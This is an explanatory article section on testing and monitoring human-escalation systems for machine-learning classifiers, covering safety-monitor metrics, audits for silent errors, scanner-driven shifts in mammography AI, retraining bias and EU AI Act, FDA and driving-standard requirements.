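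Critics make two separate arguments. The first is that police can't be relied on to check matches properly, which the arrests in Detroit and Jacksonville support. Better training and a firm requirement for independent evidence could answer much of this criticism. The second argument would apply even if every reviewer were perfect. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) states the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, objects to scanning more than three million people in a year to find a small number of suspects. Human review doesn't address this objection, because the cameras have already scanned everyone by the time an officer sees an alert. A High Court judge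 rejected the group's legal challenge in April 2026 and ruled the Met's use lawful.

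## How is an escalation system tested and kept working after release?

Testing only one step of an escalation system can miss failures in later steps. At Kenwood High School, reviewers correctly dismissed a false gun alert, but others missed the cancellation. A test of the reviewers alone would not have caught this problem. In Austin, a driverless car asked for help and the remote agent gave the wrong answer. A test that ended with the car's request would have counted this as a success.

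Separate tests also miss how the parts affect each other, such as how the threshold affects the difficulty of the reviewer's cases. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues argue in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that engineers should design a classifier as part of the larger system from the start, instead of testing it in isolation and adding it later. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulations revealed several safety violations that offline tests had missed.

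### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for a monitored system. They start from two scores for what happens after a prediction. The safety score $S$ adds up how safe the situations that follow are, and the mission score $M$ adds up the system's progress with its task. With a bar for the average over all test cases, the measures are

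$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= \bar S_{\text{monitored}} - \bar S_{\text{alone}}\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \bar S_{\text{perfect}} - \bar S_{\text{monitored}}\\
\text{availability cost} &= \bar M_{\text{alone}} - \bar M_{\text{monitored}}
\end{aligned}$$

"Alone" refers to the network without a monitor, and "perfect" to a network that makes no mistakes. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the total hazard of the network alone.

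In the simplest version for a classifier, $S$ is 0 when the system accepts a wrong prediction and 1 otherwise, and $M$ is 0 when it escalates a correct prediction and 1 otherwise. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the system escalated 400 of the network's 500 errors along with 1,100 correct predictions. Escalation raises the average safety score from 0.95 to 0.99, so the safety gain is 0.04 and the residual hazard is 0.01. The availability cost is 0.11.

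This version treats every escalated error as harmless, which assumes the reviewer is always right. A hospital can drop that assumption by setting $S$ to 0 whenever the final decision is wrong, whether the network or the reviewer made it.

| Reviewer's error rate on escalated images | Wrong final decisions | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
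| 10% | 250 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 41.6% | 724 | −0.022 | 0.072 | 0.11 |

The last row uses the error rate of participants in the wildlife-camera experiment who did not see the networks' output. With reviewers who make errors at this rate, escalation makes the system less safe than the network alone, even though the network and the monitor are the same in every row. Measures that evaluate only the monitor don't show this. For example, Zoppi and colleagues calculate how much withholding predictions reduces misclassifications, which would be 80% in all three rows.

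The choice of what to score can completely change how a monitor is judged. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a neural network to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. A monitor also triggered the brake if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, glare, sensor faults and other disturbances, and scored the results in two ways.

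| What the safety score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When scored on detection errors, the monitor caught about three-quarters of them and rarely interfered. But it prevented only about four of eight collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%. Much of that loss probably arose because braking ended the run. One early false alarm eliminated all the driving that would have followed, but counted as only one bad frame in the detection-error score.

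A needless alarm can also be dangerous. In another test, a monitor checked emergency landing sites for a drone. Rejecting a safe site sometimes left no good alternative, and the drone had to parachute down wherever it was. Selective risk can't measure this harm because it covers only accepted predictions.

### A test plan before release

A whole-system test has to include the site's own images, the people who will answer and the connections between them.

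| Test | How to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh local data | Process live images without acting on the results | Escalation rate, silent errors |
| Deliberate shifts | Add blur, fog or darkness, and try every scanner or camera model | Silent errors at each level of damage |
| Subgroups | Split the results by age, sex, ethnicity, site and device | Errors and escalations in each group |
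| Real reviewers | Mix known cases into the ordinary queue | Wrong answers, time per case |
| Surge | Multiply the normal number of requests | Longest wait, unanswered requests |
| Lost connection | Cut the link before, during and after a review | Default action, delivery of the answer |

The British mammography study shows why the first test matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how researchers chose thresholds using images from around 2016, then ran the AI silently in late 2023 and early 2024, so that its mistakes sent no woman for needless tests. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers reset the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed to stay within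 two percentage points of the first reader, whose rate was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service still missed the target by a wide margin.

Testing with deliberately shifted data can reveal problems that a few weeks of local data won't contain, such as a failing sensor or heavy fog. Ferreira and colleagues warn that simulators differ from real conditions and that recorded images never cover every threat, so neither can replace the other.

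Measuring performance in subgroups takes far more data than most single sites have. By the British study's estimate, comparing the AI with a human reader to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each subgroup, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Its mixed-ethnicity group had only 21 cancers among 1,132 women. Hospitals would probably have to pool their results to learn whether a system works equally well for smaller groups.

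The reviewer test should keep network errors about as rare as they will be in daily work, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. A hospital could hide 100 images that the network misclassified, all with known diagnoses, in the normal queue over several months. If the radiologists misjudged ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for their error rate would run from about 5% to 18%. Under the cost rule, the two ends of that range give very different thresholds, so 100 cases is a small sample.

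The surge test should send many requests with the same cause at once, as happened when San Francisco's traffic lights failed. The connection test has to cover the human's response as well as the request. In Baltimore County, such a test would have checked whether everyone who received the alert also saw the cancellation.

Developers can then release the system in stages. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, introduces its own imaging algorithms. The clinic first uses a limited release to check that the right scans reach the algorithm and that results come back fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then test it in their normal work before the clinic opens it to everyone, typically at one site first.

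### Finding silent errors after release

Engineers know the correct class of every image during testing, but after release they learn it mostly for the escalated images, because people check those. In the example with 10,000 images, reviewers would find up to 400 errors among the escalated predictions, and none of the 100 silent errors would appear in their records. The records could look the same even if the number of silent errors tripled.

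Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for active monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits or reports of harm. Nash and colleagues add that staff rarely report problems with medical devices. Following up patients can reveal missed disease, but it is slow. The British mammography study followed women for 39 months to find cancers missed in its past images, and its silent run had to use the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy.

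A random audit of accepted predictions can estimate how often the system makes silent errors. If people check 600 accepted predictions and find no errors, the Clopper–Pearson bound puts the selective risk below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 42 silent errors among 8,500 accepted predictions. If the true selective risk were 1.2%, as in the example, the audit sample would contain about seven errors on average.

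The audited predictions have to be a random sample of those the system accepted. Auditing only the least confident ones would find more errors per hour of work, but would miss the errors the network made with high confidence. If auditors overlook 30% of errors, an audit of 600 predictions that finds none supports an upper bound of only about 0.7% on the error rate. Hiding the network's prediction until auditors have given their own answer should help them overlook fewer errors.

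Spreading the audit over time helps auditors notice new faults. At ten images a day, auditing 600 takes two months. If a fault suddenly raised the selective risk to 5%, the auditors would find the first error after about two days on average. If the risk rose to only 1%, the first error would take about ten days to find, and a single error wouldn't prove that anything had changed.

### What a new scanner does to the escalation rate

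Engineers can monitor the escalation rate every day because measuring it requires no labels. A new scanner can raise or lower the rate. In the British study's past images, the AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged with one Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged with a newer one.

Swiss researchers Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a larger and more dangerous difference, which they reported in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 past mammograms from one screening programme. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer, and the researchers flagged those scoring 23 or higher.

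| Mammography device | Mammograms flagged | Cancers found by radiologists | Of these, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 62 | 2 |
| GE | 22.7% | 20 | 2 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 33 | 12 |

A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one might see its flagged cases fall by almost four-fifths and welcome the lighter workload, even though more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images would have gone unflagged. Setting a separate threshold for each device reduced the number of unflagged cancers only from 12 to eight, and Blum and colleagues chose those thresholds on the same images they used to test them. Adjusting thresholds may therefore not be enough, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some devices may be unsuitable for the AI.

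They suspect the system was trained on too few Philips images. The system's manufacturer told them most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but it has not published the details. Image processing or positioning could also explain the gap. The comparison included few cancers. It also used past images, so radiologists might have caught some of the unflagged cancers in practice.

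The equipment can also change in less visible ways. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that settings varied in ways that probably affect how images look, and that several software versions were in use on Hologic machines at the same time. A routine update could therefore cause a shift at a hospital that has bought nothing new.

### Why a steady rate proves little

A sudden jump in the escalation rate is a good reason to investigate. If a hospital processes 1,000 images a week and normally escalates 15%, the weekly rate will usually vary between about 13% and 17% by chance alone. In the British study, the rate varied more than chance would explain because the mix of women changed from week to week, which made gradual drift hard to detect.

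A steady escalation rate is much weaker evidence that the system still works. Suppose a new scanner causes the network to misclassify, with high confidence, 200 images that it used to escalate, and to give low confidence to 200 others that it still classifies correctly. The system escalates 1,500 out of 10,000 images, as before, but silent errors have risen from 100 to 300, and selective risk from 1.2% to 3.5%. If a system always sends reviewers the 15% of images with the lowest confidence, the rate can't change, however badly the network performs.

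In this case, the share of escalated predictions that prove wrong falls from 27% to 13%, which would serve as a warning. If the scanner instead created 200 new silent errors and left the escalated images as they were, the share would not change, and only the random audit or later harm to patients would reveal the errors.

Some failures happen before the network even receives an image, so no confidence score can reveal them. Mayo Clinic uses 17 algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images and don't diagnose disease, but they depend on the same scanners and connections as a classifier. According to Cook and colleagues, one algorithm for brain scans stopped running after someone changed the text label on the scans, because the routing software no longer recognised them. A weekly email with the number of runs exposed the problem. Before the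 clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

New CT scanners caused a different problem at Mayo. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024. Each failure looked unique until the team compared a year of cases and found that the new scanners often produced images that were too large or slices that were too thin. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 to 44 minutes. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and began developing a new model. In an escalation system, a similar fault could send a large part of the day's images to people at once.

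Hospitals should decide in advance how to respond to such signals. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds for a warning and for a stop, checking the system again after scanner or software changes where necessary, and keeping a plan to restore the previous version. It also treats retraining as an option once the cause is known. Retraining would not have helped, for example, the algorithm that no longer received any scans.

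### Retraining only on escalated cases

The system already collects reviewers' answers, so they are convenient training data. Ferreira and colleagues expect retraining on flagged images to make a system safer in the long run. This is plausible for errors caused by a lack of similar images in the training data, as with the bicycle on a car roof. But escalated images are a biased sample, and a network trained only on them can develop new faults.

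Suppose 5% of all X-rays show pneumonia, but 20% of the escalated ones do. A network retrained only on escalated images would overestimate how common pneumonia is by a factor of four. If the escalated images differed from the rest only in the share showing pneumonia, the network would assign a probability of about 35% to an X-ray whose true probability is 10%. The hospital would have to recalibrate its thresholds, or reviewers would receive many more images of healthy people.

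The escalated images also leave out the silent errors, which most need correcting. Using the network's accepted predictions as labels makes this worse, because all 100 silent errors then enter the training set with wrong labels.

Engineers can correct this by training on the escalated images together with 600 from the random audit, giving each audited image a weight of about 14 because it represents about 14 of the 8,500 accepted predictions. The weights restore the original proportions of escalated and accepted images, though the 600 audited images will contain only a few silent errors. Engineers also need to keep a second set of audited images out of training to test the new network.

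### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

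After a postponement in July 2026, these duties are due to apply from December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no confidence threshold, maximum selective risk or audit size. It also doesn't specify how many people must check a result, except in its two-person rule for biometric identification. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a list of what to monitor, which is not part of the law. The list includes changes in the images, calibration, error rates and how often doctors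 override the algorithm.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to changes in performance after release. Separate guidance covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future updates and the tests they must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. Such a plan could cover a new threshold for each scanner. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the manufacturer proposes the threshold and the evidence for it.

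For automated driving, two voluntary standards address these problems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera network mistaking a crate for a shadow. It calls for developers to look for situations that trigger such failures, test for unknown ones and keep watching after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers must also define indicators that show whether the argument still holds on the road. One indicator could be the share of remote requests that agents answer correctly within ten seconds.

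Neither standard prescribes a confidence threshold or a maximum number of requests per agent. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same standard and choose very different thresholds, as long as each could justify its own.
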